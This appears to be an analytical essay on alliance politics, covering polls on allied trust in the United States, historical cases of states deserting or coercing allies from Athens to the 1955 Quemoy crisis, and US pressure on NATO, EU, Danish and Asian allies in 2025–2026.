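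Japanese opinion is harder to interpret because the answers depend heavily on the question. In an Asahi newspaper poll in spring 2025, 77 percent doubted that the United States would protect Japan in an emergency, as Asia Business Daily's *"America First" Policy Under Trump Administration Fuels Distrust* reported. A poll that asked about strengthening Japan's defences found 58 percent in favour of higher spending and 41 percent against, according to The Star's *74% of Japanese want stronger defence* (2026). But in IHJ's *Japan South Korea U.S. Joint Opinion Poll* (2026), only 34 percent wanted an increase. That question first mentioned American demands on NATO allies and also offered the option of keeping spending at its current level. Either feature could explain the lower figure, so the comparison doesn't prove that American pressure reduces Japanese support for higher spending.

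Support for defence spending also weakens when pollsters mention its cost. Newswav reported that 63 percent of Italians, 59 percent of Austrians and 56 percent of Germans opposed cutting domestic public spending to pay for defence. Few Japanese respondents thought higher taxes were the best way to fund it. Building an alternative to the patron's protection takes many years of such spending, so clients will probably become less dependent more slowly than polls suggest.

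### From opinions to policy

A dependent ally's government may concede to its patron even when the public disapproves of the patron's conduct. Leppo cites research showing that officials and the public usually respond to survey experiments in the same direction and to a similar degree, but officials must also deal with the patron's reaction. In Pew's 2026 survey, 85 percent of South Koreans disapproved of Trump's handling of tariffs, yet their legislature approved a trade deal after he threatened to raise them. European leaders also made their 2025 spending pledge largely to satisfy the United States, according to The Loop's *What Americans really think when European allies don't cooperate*.

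A patron can threaten a client government into signing a trade deal, but public opinion probably matters more when the patron wants troops. It may be much harder to get a government to send soldiers to a war its voters oppose. In March 2026 Stanford researchers tested arguments for a Japanese deployment in Iran. APARC's *Energy Security Nudges Japanese Opinion on Military Deployment in Iran* reports that mentioning Japan's dependence on imported energy raised support, while appealing to the alliance with the United States had no measurable effect. Most respondents still opposed sending troops.

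In August 2026 Trump ordered cuts to joint exercises with South Korea, citing its apparent reluctance to help in Iran. President Lee Jae Myung responded by renewing his call for military independence from the United States. That spring, only 57 percent of South Koreans had called the United States reliable, but 84 percent had named it their country's most important ally. Lee therefore has public support for relying less on America, but would probably face strong opposition if he tried to end the alliance.

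## Historical cases: what followed when states abandoned an ally

A government that distrusts a partner has to decide whether to sign the next treaty with it, a decision that survey respondents don't face. Over roughly the past three centuries, Britain, Savoy, Italy and Egypt each left an ally and soon had others. A fifth case, a 1950s dispute over small islands off the Chinese coast, offers better evidence of what the other allies thought.

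### Britain makes a separate peace, 1711–1713

From 1701, England (Britain after 1707), the Dutch Republic and the Austrian Habsburgs fought Louis XIV of France over who would inherit the Spanish empire. Their treaty forbade any of them to negotiate peace without the others. Britain was in many ways the patron, since its subsidies and loans kept several allied armies in the field and the Dutch relied on it to win them a line of fortresses against France.

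A Tory government took office in Britain in 1710 and wanted to end the expensive War of the Spanish Succession. The next year the emperor died, and his brother Charles, whom the allies were trying to put on the Spanish throne, inherited Austria as well. An allied victory would now have created another overly powerful dynasty. British ministers negotiated secretly with France and signed preliminary terms in October 1711. In May 1712 they ordered their commander in the Netherlands, the Duke of Ormonde, to avoid battle and to hide the order from his allies, but they told the French about it. British troops left the allied army in July. Days later the French defeated part of that army at Denain, then retook several fortresses.

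The Treaty of Utrecht (1713) gave Britain Gibraltar, Minorca, Newfoundland, Nova Scotia and a thirty-year contract to supply enslaved Africans to Spanish America. The Dutch, who couldn't continue the war without Britain, also signed and got fewer fortresses than Britain had promised them in 1709. Austria fought on for a year, then settled for the southern Netherlands and most of Spain's possessions in Italy.

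The Catalans lost the most. In 1705 an English envoy had promised to protect their laws if they rebelled against Philip V, the French candidate for the Spanish throne. Britain withdrew its forces, Barcelona surrendered in September 1714 after a siege of more than a year, and Philip abolished most of Catalonia's institutions. No other power would protect the Catalans, so they had no way to punish Britain.

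Britain's Tory ministers suffered more than the country did for deserting its allies in the War of the Spanish Succession. The Elector of Hanover, one of the deserted allies, became King George I in 1714 and dismissed the Tories, and Parliament impeached their leaders. Britain signed a defensive alliance with Austria in 1716, and by January 1717 it was also allied with the Dutch and France. The change of government presumably made Britain easier to trust, but its old allies also wanted its money and ships.

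Resentment could last longer when the deserted ally could find another partner. Frederick the Great of Prussia felt betrayed when Britain stopped his subsidy in 1762. He allied with Russia two years later and turned down British approaches, and Britain fought the American War of Independence without a great power on its side. Historians disagree about how much ending the subsidy contributed to Britain's isolation, since Britain had little to offer continental powers in those years.

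### Savoy and Italy change sides

Victor Amadeus II, Duke of Savoy, was a client who broke his word repeatedly. His small state lay across the Alpine passes between France and Spanish-ruled Milan, so both sides wanted him as an ally. He joined a coalition against Louis XIV in 1690 and relied on its troops and money. In 1696 he made a separate peace with Louis, who returned the land France had occupied, gave up the fortress of Pinerolo, and agreed to marry his grandson to the duke's daughter. The duke then helped the French besiege a town in Milanese territory until his former allies agreed to stop fighting in Italy.

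Duke Victor Amadeus II of Savoy began the War of the Spanish Succession on the French side. But Louis XIV's grandson was now King of Spain and therefore ruled Milan, so Savoy had the same family on both borders and could no longer play one neighbour off against the other. In 1703 the duke negotiated with Austria, which promised him part of the Milanese lands, while England and the Dutch promised subsidies. Louis found out and disarmed the duke's soldiers, and French armies then occupied most of his territory. They besieged Turin, his capital, in 1706 until an Austrian army rescued it. At Utrecht he received Sicily and the title of king.

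Victor Amadeus II of Savoy could gain by changing sides only while rival powers competed for his support. In 1718 Britain, France and Austria agreed among themselves that he should exchange Sicily for Sardinia, a much poorer island. Spain, the only other power that might have backed him, had just invaded Sicily, so he accepted. His family kept the royal title and eventually became kings of Italy.

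Italy changed sides in 1915. It had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but it bought most of its coal from Britain, and the British navy could threaten its long coastline. When war broke out in August 1914, Italy declared itself neutral. This arguably did not breach the alliance, because the alliance was defensive and Austria-Hungary had attacked Serbia without consulting Italy.

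The Italian government negotiated with both sides. Austria-Hungary, under German pressure, eventually offered the Italian-speaking Trentino and a little more for continued neutrality. In the secret Treaty of London of April 1915, Britain, France and Russia promised Italy much more if it would fight on their side, including the Trentino, South Tyrol, Trieste, Istria and part of the Dalmatian coast. Italy declared war on Austria-Hungary in May.

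About 600,000 Italian soldiers died. The peace settlement gave Italy most of the promised land, but not most of Dalmatia. Italy also didn't get the port of Fiume, which it now demanded although the treaty hadn't promised it. Prime Minister Orlando walked out of the Paris peace conference in April 1919 and returned two weeks later without winning any concessions. Nationalists complained of a "mutilated victory", and Mussolini used their anger.

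There is little sign that Britain and France were punishing Italy for deserting its old allies. President Wilson had not signed the Treaty of London and objected to putting large Slavic populations under Italian rule. Italy had also lost the bargaining power it had in 1915, when it could still choose a side. By 1919 it had fought the war, Austria-Hungary had collapsed, and nobody needed the Italian army. This resembles hold-up, except that the main objector had never agreed to the terms. Italy did get more territory than Austria-Hungary had offered. But the former prime minister Giovanni Giolitti had argued that Italy could gain a good deal without fighting, and compared with that, the switch looks like a bad bargain.

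### Egypt changes patrons

Israel defeated Egypt in 1967 and occupied the Sinai peninsula. The Soviet Union rebuilt the Egyptian army, sent thousands of advisers and signed a friendship treaty with Egypt in 1971. Egypt depended on the Soviets for weapons and spare parts. In July 1972 President Anwar Sadat, who thought Moscow was withholding the arms he needed to recover Sinai, expelled most of the advisers. The Soviet Union responded early in 1973 by sending more weapons, probably to avoid losing its most important Arab client, and Egypt used them to attack Israel that October.

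Sadat then turned to the United States, the only country with enough influence over Israel to secure a withdrawal. American diplomacy produced two partial withdrawals by 1975. The Soviet Union refused to postpone Egypt's debt payments and held back spare parts, and in 1976 Sadat cancelled the friendship treaty. He made peace with Israel in March 1979. By April 1982 Egypt had recovered nearly all of Sinai and become one of the largest recipients of American aid.

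The other Arab states imposed the worst reprisals on Egypt, and did so because it had made peace with Israel, not because it had broken with Moscow. The Arab states had agreed in 1967 not to make peace with Israel, and Egypt was the strongest military power among them. Within days of the treaty, the others suspended Egypt from the Arab League and decided to move the League's headquarters from Cairo to Tunis. Most of them broke off diplomatic relations, and the Gulf states ended their aid. In 1981, Islamist soldiers whose grievances included the peace killed Sadat.

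The Arab states' punishment of Egypt for its treaty with Israel lasted most of a decade, but American money made it bearable. Iraq, at war with Iran from 1980, needed Egyptian weapons, and other Arab governments wanted Egypt's support against Iran. Most restored relations in late 1987. The Arab League readmitted Egypt in 1989 and moved its headquarters back to Cairo the following year. Egypt's partners took it back even though it had kept the treaty throughout.

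### Cases chosen for how they ended

These examples are famous partly because the states that changed sides prospered, so they leave out those that tried and failed. Joachim Murat, whom Napoleon had made King of Naples, deserted him for Austria in January 1814 and kept his throne. A year later he turned on Austria, lost the war and was executed by firing squad. In October 1944 Hungary's ruler, Miklós Horthy, announced an armistice with the Soviet Union, and his German allies promptly forced him to resign and installed a fascist government.

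A few cases can disprove the claim that states always suffer lasting exclusion for breaking an alliance, but they can't show how often a state benefits from breaking one or what each state would have gained by staying. If Britain had fought on in 1712, it might have got a better peace or just a longer war.

Comparing one state at different dates is more informative than comparing different states. Victor Amadeus's record was worse in 1703 than in 1696, yet he was offered at least as much, and he did badly in 1718, when nobody was bidding against the great powers. The number of bidders explains this better than his reputation does. But the treaties don't show whether his partners trusted him less and paid him anyway, and a historian would need governments' private papers to find out.

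### Loyalty and reliability

In *What Allies Want* (2020), Henry studied the First Taiwan Strait Crisis of 1954–55, when American officials feared that letting down one client would ruin their other alliances in Asia. They were following deterrence theory, which holds that a state that fails one ally gets a reputation for disloyalty and loses the confidence of the rest. Mercer denied that loyalty earns a state any credit, but he too assumed that allies would like to see a state stay loyal to its other allies. Henry thinks they often would not, and disputes that assumption.

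Henry defines loyalty as giving an ally the support it can expect under both the treaty and the looser understandings around it. He defines reliability as the degree to which two allies agree on which interests matter and how to pursue them. An unreliable ally may be too timid, which raises the risk of abandonment, or too aggressive, which raises the risk of entrapment. If a patron can save only one of two clients under attack, each client wants the patron to be disloyal to the other.

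On this view, a client that sees its patron break a promise to another state learns about the patron's priorities rather than concluding that the patron breaks promises by nature. The client may welcome what it learns. It will worry, and try to protect itself, only if those priorities differ from its own.

### A promise made and withdrawn

In 1949 Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists lost the Chinese civil war and retreated to Taiwan. From June 1950 they depended on the American navy for protection. They also held Quemoy and Matsu, small island groups near the mainland and more than 100 miles from Taiwan. The United States helped the Nationalists defend these islands but had never publicly promised to defend them itself. On 3 September 1954 Communist artillery began shelling Quemoy.

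President Eisenhower thought Quemoy mattered only psychologically. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that its loss would start a chain of retreats across Asia, but he thought that defending it might require nuclear weapons. In December the United States signed a defence treaty covering Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores. Dulles kept the wording vague enough that Beijing couldn't be sure whether the treaty covered the other islands.

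In January 1955 Communist forces attacked the Tachen Islands, 200 miles north of Taiwan. Eisenhower decided to help the Nationalists evacuate the islands and, in exchange for their withdrawal, to announce publicly that the United States would defend Quemoy. Because Britain objected to the announcement, the Americans instead made the promise to Chiang privately, extended it to Matsu, and warned him that they might disavow it if it leaked. He evacuated the Tachens in February.

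In April Eisenhower withdrew the promise. He sent two officials to persuade Chiang to leave Quemoy and Matsu as well, offering a division of marines on Taiwan and a blockade of part of the Chinese coast. Dulles wrote in his *Message From the Secretary of State to the Assistant Secretary of State* that the January decision was "now altered", and he wanted to be sure that there could be "no future charge of bad faith". Walter Robertson, one of the two officials, was less comfortable. His *Message From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs* reported that Chiang had relied on Eisenhower's personal word to force the earlier evacuation through a hostile cabinet, and now feared that the Americans would back away again whenever their allies pressed them.

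The United States had broken a promise after Chiang had carried out his side of the deal. He remained an ally because he had nowhere else to go, but he refused to leave the islands when told to. Dulles suspected that he was gambling on a Communist attack that would also hit Taiwan and bring the Americans in. The immediate danger passed when China's premier, Zhou Enlai, offered talks on 24 April.

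Shelling resumed in 1958. By then the Nationalists had a third of their forces on the islands, and Eisenhower warned that losing those troops would endanger Taiwan itself, as TIME's *Plain Warning* reported. The Nationalists depended too heavily on the United States to leave the alliance, but they had found another way to limit its choices, by stationing troops where it could not accept losing them.

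### What the other allies wanted

Henry traced the reactions of seven American allies through American and Australian archives:

| Ally | What it wanted | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Nationalist withdrawal from the islands | Backed a UN ceasefire plan, then called publicly for withdrawal |
| New Zealand | A ceasefire | Introduced the UN plan, but only once there was no public guarantee of Quemoy |
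| Australia | Withdrawal | Suggested that it might join in guaranteeing Taiwan in exchange |
| Canada | No war over the islands | Warned that the Americans would fight alone if they used nuclear weapons |
| Japan | Peace at almost any price | Made its opposition known, and later renegotiated its alliance |
| Philippines | Defence of the islands | Pleaded with American diplomats |
| South Korea | A wider war | Urged a firm stand |

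Five of the seven wanted the United States to be less loyal to Chiang. The British were the bluntest. *Atomic War Over Quemoy?* quotes a February message in which Churchill told Eisenhower that a war to keep the islands for Chiang "would not be defensible here".

Kelly (2014), in *The Australian-American Alliance, Recognition of China and the 1954-55 Quemoy-Matsu Crisis*, found that Australia's foreign minister, Richard Casey, was already distinguishing Taiwan from the offshore islands on 25 August, nine days before the shelling began. One of his officials worried that the ANZUS pact would oblige Australia to respond if China attacked American forces in the Taiwan Strait.

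Japan is the most telling case because American officials misjudged it. Dulles kept insisting that a retreat would shake Japanese confidence, but the American embassy in Tokyo was reporting the opposite, and the ambassador predicted that the Japanese would be relieved if the islands were lost. The United States had the right to use its bases in Japan for a war with China without asking the Japanese government, so the Japanese feared that such a war would reach them. The revised treaty of 1960 sharply limited that right, although domestic politics also drove the revision.

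Allied pressure was one of two main reasons for Eisenhower's change of mind. Early in 1955, Bowie had argued in his *Memorandum From the Director of the Policy Planning Staff* that a Nationalist withdrawal from the islands would win allied and UN support for defending Taiwan itself. The other was a report in late March that subversion on Taiwan was under control, which eased the fear that Chiang's government would collapse if he gave up the islands.

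### Objections to Henry's account

Henry's theory can fit many outcomes, because he can attribute an ally's reaction to its interests whether it applauds or complains. The Philippines and South Korea took no comfort from American support for Taiwan and worried about American wavering, which Henry acknowledges is what Mercer would have predicted. But some evidence would have counted against Henry. For example, an ally might have feared a war over the islands and still wanted the Americans to fight for the sake of their reputation, but he found no such ally among the seven.

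The stakes were also low for the five allies that wanted restraint. They were willing to see Chiang lose some islands, but Japan, for example, would have approved of defending Taiwan itself. They weren't fond of Chiang either. Britain had recognised the Communist government in 1950, and Kelly quotes a New Zealand report from 1952 that calls the Australians "very anti" Chiang. Their advice is therefore weak evidence of how they would have judged the United States for abandoning a popular ally's home territory.

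Simón (2021), in *Article Review 1063*, accepted that allies may have good reasons to oppose a patron's commitments to others in a crisis, but pointed out that Henry's theory leaves out peacetime, when allies form most of their expectations. Simón also questioned whether the islands were a test of an alliance, since the treaty was deliberately ambiguous about them. He suggested that an ally may tolerate a patron's conduct in a distant region as long as the patron's forces remain available to it.

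The Brussels research centre that Simón directs later described a tension between that concern for priority and a concern for reputation. According to CSDS (2023), allies in Europe and Asia also have an interest in Washington supporting all of its allies, because failing one weakens the guarantee to the others. This concern for reputation is closer to what Dulles believed.

The evidence is also limited because the breach happened in secret and the feared attack on Quemoy never came. Henry's documents record what allies asked for beforehand, but not whether they would have trusted the United States less after watching the islands fall. He cautions against generalizing from a single case. In *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* (2022), Henry extended the argument to five episodes in American alliances in Asia between 1949 and 1969, and added that the United States can use its treatment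 of one ally to show others what conduct it will accept.

### Asking the same question about Taiwan today

Michael Hunzeker and Mark Christopher asked more than 100 experts on Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States what would follow if the Americans did or didn't defend Taiwan. According to Small Wars Journal's *Book Review* (2026), they concluded that America's Asian allies care more about its ability to protect them than about its willingness to defend others. They define reliability more narrowly than Henry does, as being willing and able to protect an ally's core interests. They argue that the United States could survive the damage to its reputation from abandoning Taiwan, but that it would be worse to lose the military strength its allies rely on, which could happen in a costly war over Taiwan.

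The answers concerned a hypothetical war, and many South Korean experts were reluctant to discuss it. Christopher's explanation, reported in the Korea Society's *America's Taiwan Dilemma*, is that Japan and South Korea would probably move closer to Washington even if they were angry or no longer trusted it, because they can't hold off China alone and don't want to live under its dominance.

Henry found a similar inequality among U.S. allies in 1955. The United States could safely ignore the Philippines and South Korea because neither had another patron, but it had to take Britain and Japan seriously. Dependent allies can still prepare for abandonment. When President Carter planned to withdraw troops from South Korea in the 1970s, Japan responded by beginning a new period of military and economic cooperation with Seoul.

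## Historical cases: what patrons obtained by threatening dependent allies

Most of the states in the previous cases left one partner for another. A patron can also stay in an alliance and use its clients' dependence to demand more from them. It may threaten to withdraw, give less help or, as ancient Athens did, attack any client that tries to leave.

### Athens and its allies

In 478 BC Greek cities around the Aegean Sea formed an alliance under Athens, now called the Delian League, to continue the war against Persia. Some cities contributed warships and crews, and others paid money. The Athenian historian Thucydides wrote (book 1, chapter 99) that many allies disliked serving far from home and chose to pay instead of sending ships. Athens spent the money on its own fleet, so allies that later rebelled had neither the ships nor the experience to fight. Thucydides blamed the allies themselves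 for this.

Athens's allies had disbanded their forces and lost their outside option. Athens forced Naxos back into the League around 470 BC. When Thasos rebelled in 465 over its markets and a mine, Athens besieged it for more than two years, took its ships and the mine, and made it pull down its walls. Sparta had promised to help Thasos, but an earthquake and a revolt at home prevented it. By Thucydides' figures, the allies paid 460 talents of silver a year at the start and about 600 by 431, though the League had also grown. Athens had been exploiting its allies for more than fifty years when it lost a huge expedition to Sicily in 413. Sparta, soon with Persian money, then offered rebels more dependable support, and many allies rebelled.

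### Which allies a patron can press

Snyder observed that a patron has more bargaining power when its allies are unsure of its protection. Yet for decades the United States has used troops, visits and speeches to try to convince its allies that it will defend them. Blankenship (2018), in *Promises under Pressure*, argued that a patron gives up this bargaining power to reassure the allies that could most plausibly leave and whose loss would hurt the patron most. He counts smaller steps as leaving, such as building nuclear weapons or improving relations with the patron's rival.

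An ally's threats to leave are hard to study directly, because a patron that fears one will try to prevent it. Blankenship therefore looked at conditions that make leaving easier, such as an ally's military potential and the other partners available to it. He used automated text analysis to measure how much the United States reassured its allies between 1950 and 2010. He also studied the allies' military spending, support for American bases and participation in American wars.

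His case studies cover West Germany, Britain, South Korea and Japan in the 1960s and 1970s. American officials saw reassurance as a way to keep these allies from seeking nuclear weapons or a settlement with the Soviet Union. The United States still obtained large contributions, especially from West Germany and South Korea, which both had dangerous neighbours. Doubts about American reliability after the Vietnam War made allies more willing to contribute in the early 1970s. A reputation for abandoning allies can therefore increase contributions from those the patron has not abandoned.

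In 1966, the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser proposed that the largest member of an alliance pays a disproportionate share, because its contribution matters most, while small members free ride. Blankenship's later bargaining theory adds that large allies are also the hardest to press, because they could arm themselves or find other partners, and the patron can't easily do without them. The smallest allies are easy to frighten but have little to give.

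Patrons gain most by pressuring mid-sized allies with a threatening neighbour. *Managing the Dilemmas of Alliance Burden Sharing* (Blankenship 2024) describes the ideal target as an ally that can contribute "enough to make a difference, but not enough to become truly independent", such as South Korea and, more recently, Poland. Blankenship recommends pairing threats with a promise of protection for allies that contribute. In the 1960s and 1970s, American presidents could make their threats more believable by pointing to congressional pressure for troop withdrawals.

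A dangerous neighbour makes a client more dependent on its patron and also more inclined to arm for its own reasons, so the effect of the patron's pressure is hard to isolate. Poland, for example, might have spent heavily on defence without any American demands.

Clients can sometimes threaten their patrons too. East Germany pressed a reluctant Soviet Union to build the Berlin Wall by threatening to move closer to China.

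### Four allies in the 1960s and 1970s

Priebe, Pollmann and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Act*, a study from the American research institute RAND, examined what four allies did when the United States reduced its support:

| Ally | What the United States cut | How the ally responded |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1960–1970 | Troops, from over 270,000 in 1962 to about 210,000 in 1970 | Bought American weapons to offset the cost of the troops, but did not raise defence spending |
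| South Korea, 1969–1979 | A third of about 60,000 troops, and most military aid | Nearly doubled defence spending by 1974 and began a nuclear weapons programme |
| Japan, 1969–1975 | Troops, from about 85,000 to 48,000 | Raised defence spending by 53 percent in real terms between 1969 and 1976 |
| Taiwan, 1969–1979 | All troops, and then the defence treaty | Raised defence spending, found new arms suppliers and made more weapons itself |

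All four first tried to prevent or limit the cuts, and none switched to the rival side. The United States kept its treaties with three of them and ended the one with Taiwan by giving the required notice. These cases therefore show what happens when a patron gives dependent allies less than they expected, which is milder than breaking a treaty.

Blankenship counts West Germany as a success for American pressure, while Priebe and colleagues found only a modest response, partly because they measured different things. West Germany bought American arms in dollars, which paid the United States directly, but it cut its own defence budget when its economy slowed in the mid-1960s. Its leaders did not expect a complete American withdrawal because they thought the United States needed to hold West Germany for its own reasons. Rigid American demands for payment also helped bring down a government that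 had tried to meet them, which opened the way for a new policy of engagement with the Soviet bloc.

South Korea had more to fear, because North Korean commandos had attacked its presidential residence in 1968 and the United States had declined to retaliate. The United States then cut its troops in South Korea while South Korean soldiers were fighting beside Americans in Vietnam. American military aid fell from $602 million in 1969 to $88 million in 1974, while South Korea's own military spending rose from $283 million to $552 million. That increase replaced about half of the lost aid, not counting American credit for buying weapons.

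The South Korean government also started work on nuclear weapons. The Ford administration forced it to stop, using threats, assurances and pressure on foreign suppliers. Because the United States still protected South Korea, it could threaten to stop doing so and thereby prevent its client from becoming less dependent. Taiwan scaled back its own nuclear programme under similar pressure. But Priebe and colleagues point out that the assurances that persuade an ally to give up nuclear weapons also make it less eager to pay for conventional ones.

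President Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw all American ground combat troops from South Korea within four or five years. Congress, his generals and Japan objected, and new intelligence raised estimates of the size of North Korea's army. He suspended the plan in July 1979, after only about 3,000 troops had left. Weeks earlier, at a summit in Seoul, President Park Chung-hee had agreed to spend more than 6 percent of national income on defence.

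Carter thus obtained higher South Korean military spending by announcing a withdrawal that he mostly did not carry out. But the spending was already climbing. South Korea introduced a special defence tax after the fall of South Vietnam in 1975, and its military budget roughly doubled in real terms between 1974 and 1977, then grew by about half over the next four years. Carter seems to have wanted the withdrawal for its own sake, so it was probably not a planned bluff, which may be why the South Koreans believed him.

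Priebe and colleagues warned that their cases might be a poor guide to bigger changes, such as new economic demands on allies or American territorial expansion. The United States made both economic and territorial demands on its allies in 2025 and 2026.

### The NATO pledge of 2025

In January 2025, at the start of his second term, Donald Trump demanded that NATO members spend 5 percent of GDP on defence, up from their target of 2 percent. In March he said he wouldn't defend members that didn't pay. At The Hague in June, the allies agreed to reach 5 percent by 2035, with at least 3.5 percent for core military needs and up to 1.5 percent for related items such as bridges and protecting computer networks. They will review the plan in 2029, after Trump's term ends.

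In the summit declaration, the allies cited the long-term threat from Russia as a reason for the increase. They were unlikely to cite the American president's threats there too, so separating the two causes requires other evidence.

Much of the increase in NATO allies' defense spending came before Trump returned to office. Three allies met the 2 percent target in 2014 and 22 did in 2024, with the steepest growth after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Over that decade, average spending by Canada and the European members rose from about 1.4 to 2 percent of GDP. Trump's demands in his first term may explain a little of this increase.

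Fear of Russia also explains much of the difference in defense spending between allies. Poland was already spending about 4 percent of GDP in 2024, while Spain, far from Russia, insisted in 2025 that 2.1 percent was enough. Trump threatened to punish Spain through trade, but it trades as part of the EU, which makes it hard to single out. By April 2026 an internal Pentagon email listed suspending Spain from NATO among possible punishments for allies that had not supported the Iran war (Stewart and Ali 2026, *US withdrawing 5,000 troops from Germany, US officials say*).

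The sudden change in Germany is harder to attribute to Russia alone. Two years after the invasion, Blankenship thought Germany's commitment to 2 percent might prove fleeting. In March 2025 the German parliament amended the constitution to exempt most defence spending from limits on borrowing, and the government soon planned to reach 3.5 percent by 2029. Russia's war had changed little that winter, but Trump had quarrelled publicly with President Zelensky and briefly stopped American military aid to Ukraine. Germany had also held an election, and the winner, Friedrich Merz, said that night that he wanted Europe to become independent of the United States step by step.

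American threats and Russia's war each made the other more frightening, so their effects can't simply be added together. A threat to leave would have alarmed fewer Europeans without the war, and while the United States was still dependable, the war had led to smaller and slower increases in defense spending in most of western Europe. Trump got the spending he wanted, but Merz's remark suggests that Germany was spending more partly to reduce its dependence on the United States.

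Japan's rise in defense spending began even earlier, when its government decided in 2022 to reach 2 percent of GDP by the 2027 financial year, mainly out of concern about China. In autumn 2025 a new prime minister brought that date forward by two years, so American pressure may have affected the timing more than the target.

### The EU trade deal

In July 2025 Trump threatened to put a 30 percent tariff on goods from the EU on 1 August. On 27 July he and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed on 15 percent for most goods. The EU agreed to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods. It also said it intended to buy $750 billion of American energy over three years and that European companies would invest $600 billion in the United States. The Commission can't order companies to do either, so these statements were worth much less to Trump than the tariff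 terms.

The EU had prepared retaliation against €93 billion of American exports but suspended it. Maroš Šefčovič, its trade commissioner, defended the deal by saying that it was also about security and Ukraine. That August, Sabine Weyand, the Commission's senior trade official, said more bluntly that member states had not been willing to risk an escalation during a land war in Europe, when they depended on the United States. Russia's war had worsened Europe's outside option in the security alliance, so it accepted worse terms in trade.

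Officials defending an unpopular deal have an incentive to blame circumstances, and other countries' experience suggests that dependence on American protection doesn't fully explain the EU's terms. China, which doesn't need that protection, retaliated in April 2025 and got most of the new tariffs lifted within about a month, but it also controlled exports of rare earth metals that American factories needed. Switzerland, which is not in NATO, faced a 39 percent tariff for several months before agreeing to 15 percent. Exposure to the American market was therefore enough for the United States to get terms like the EU's, although dependence on American protection probably made the Europeans give in sooner.

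Not all of Trump's gains have lasted. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of his tariffs did not authorise them, so his administration had to find other legal grounds. The dispute over Greenland had also delayed the European Parliament's approval of the EU's side of the deal.

### Greenland

Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark, a NATO member. Trump wanted it for the United States and refused to rule out military or economic force. In January 2026 he announced tariffs on eight European countries, including Denmark, that would last until they accepted a sale. The European Parliament froze its work on the trade deal, EU leaders discussed retaliation, and American share prices fell sharply. He withdrew the threat within days, after meeting NATO's secretary general.

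After months of quiet negotiation, Trump and the prime ministers of Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement in New York on 22 September 2026. The United States may expand Pituffik, its existing base, and open new defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. It may also propose others. If the parties can't agree on the details within 90 days, the question goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. The article on defence areas provides no way to break a deadlock between ministers.

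The Greenland agreement has no end date, according to ABC News' *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump* (2026). It bars countries outside NATO from having military installations in Greenland. If Greenland becomes independent, it must stay in NATO and take on Denmark's obligations. The United States also gains a say over sensitive foreign investments there, and any change to the terms requires mutual agreement, as Percival (2026) reported in *Trump secures Greenland military deal*.

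Greenland's parliament approved the deal on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions (Sweden Herald, *Greenland's Parliament Approves US Defence Agreement, Denmark to Vote on November 19*, 2026). Denmark's parliament followed on 19 November by 109 votes to none. The last step before it takes effect is a diplomatic note to Washington (ABC News, *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US*, 2026).

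Trump has described the deal as permanent American control over Greenland's security, while Denmark and Greenland insist that they gave up no sovereignty, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, Denmark and Greenland reach security deal over Arctic island*. Both descriptions fit parts of the text. Trump did not get the island, and the United States reaffirms Denmark's sovereignty over it in the preamble.

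The effect of the threats is hard to measure, because a 1951 agreement already let the United States run bases in Greenland, and Danish leaders had said before the crisis that they were open to a larger American presence. The United States might have obtained the new sites simply by asking. Its say over investments and the terms that would bind an independent Greenland look more like concessions made under pressure. In return, Denmark received a promise that the United States would respect its sovereignty, but no court will enforce that promise, and NATO's founding treaty already obliged the United States not to threaten force against Denmark.

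### Troops in Germany and Poland

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would withdraw 5,000 of about 35,000 active-duty personnel from Germany over the next six to twelve months. Merz, by then chancellor, had said that week that Iran was humiliating the United States in talks to end the war. A senior Pentagon official called recent German remarks "inappropriate and unhelpful", Stewart and Ali reported, and also presented the cut as part of a shift towards Europe defending itself.

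The US army cancelled a deployment to Poland, which the Pentagon was praising as a model ally. Just over a week later, Trump announced that he was sending Poland 5,000 troops and credited his relationship with its president, as Noury (2026) reported in *In shift, Trump announces deployment of 5,000 US troops to Poland*. In June, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, began a six-month review of American forces in Europe after condemning the allies' inaction over Iran, according to CBS News' *Hegseth announces review of U.S. forces in Europe, blasts "shameful" NATO allies*.

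These cases differ considerably from the pressure that Blankenship recommends. Germany had raised its defense spending, yet the Pentagon announced a troop withdrawal over a remark by the German chancellor. Poland had done everything asked of it and was still unsure for a week whether the soldiers were coming. Dependent allies that see this have less reason to spend more on defense.

The threatened cuts also shrank. In September, options on the Pentagon's list would have withdrawn 25,000 to 40,000 of the roughly 80,000 American troops in Europe, according to Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026), citing NBC. Congress had restricted cuts below 76,000 troops, but the restriction applied only to money from the 2026 budget year, which ended that month. Meanwhile, the brigade in Vilseck, Bavaria, that officials had chosen to withdraw had made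 no concrete preparations to leave, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Donald Trump wollte 5000 US-Soldaten aus Vilseck abziehen*.

By mid-November allies expected a total cut of about 5,000 troops, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026). People familiar with the discussions said the planned cut had shrunk because the administration was pleased with higher allied spending and Pentagon leaders had realised how much the war against Iran relied on European bases. Countries bordering Russia had also offered to pay some of the cost of stationing troops there. Trump had yet to announce a final decision, and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections will make large cuts harder.

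The threats probably helped raise spending and win offers of payment, but they didn't bring the allies into the war. The allies said they had no obligation to join a war that the United States and Israel had chosen to start. Their bases also gave them some protection against larger cuts. Wes Streeting, Britain's defence secretary, told reporters that American troops were in Europe "because it benefits the US".

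### What allies did to depend less

In May 2025 the EU set up SAFE, a fund to lend its members €150 billion for weapons. Normally, no more than 35 percent of the cost of the parts may come from outside the EU, its close partners and Ukraine. Canada, which Trump had repeatedly said should become an American state, later joined SAFE. Norway chose British frigates over an American alternative, Spain decided not to buy the American F-35 fighter, and Denmark picked a French-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot.

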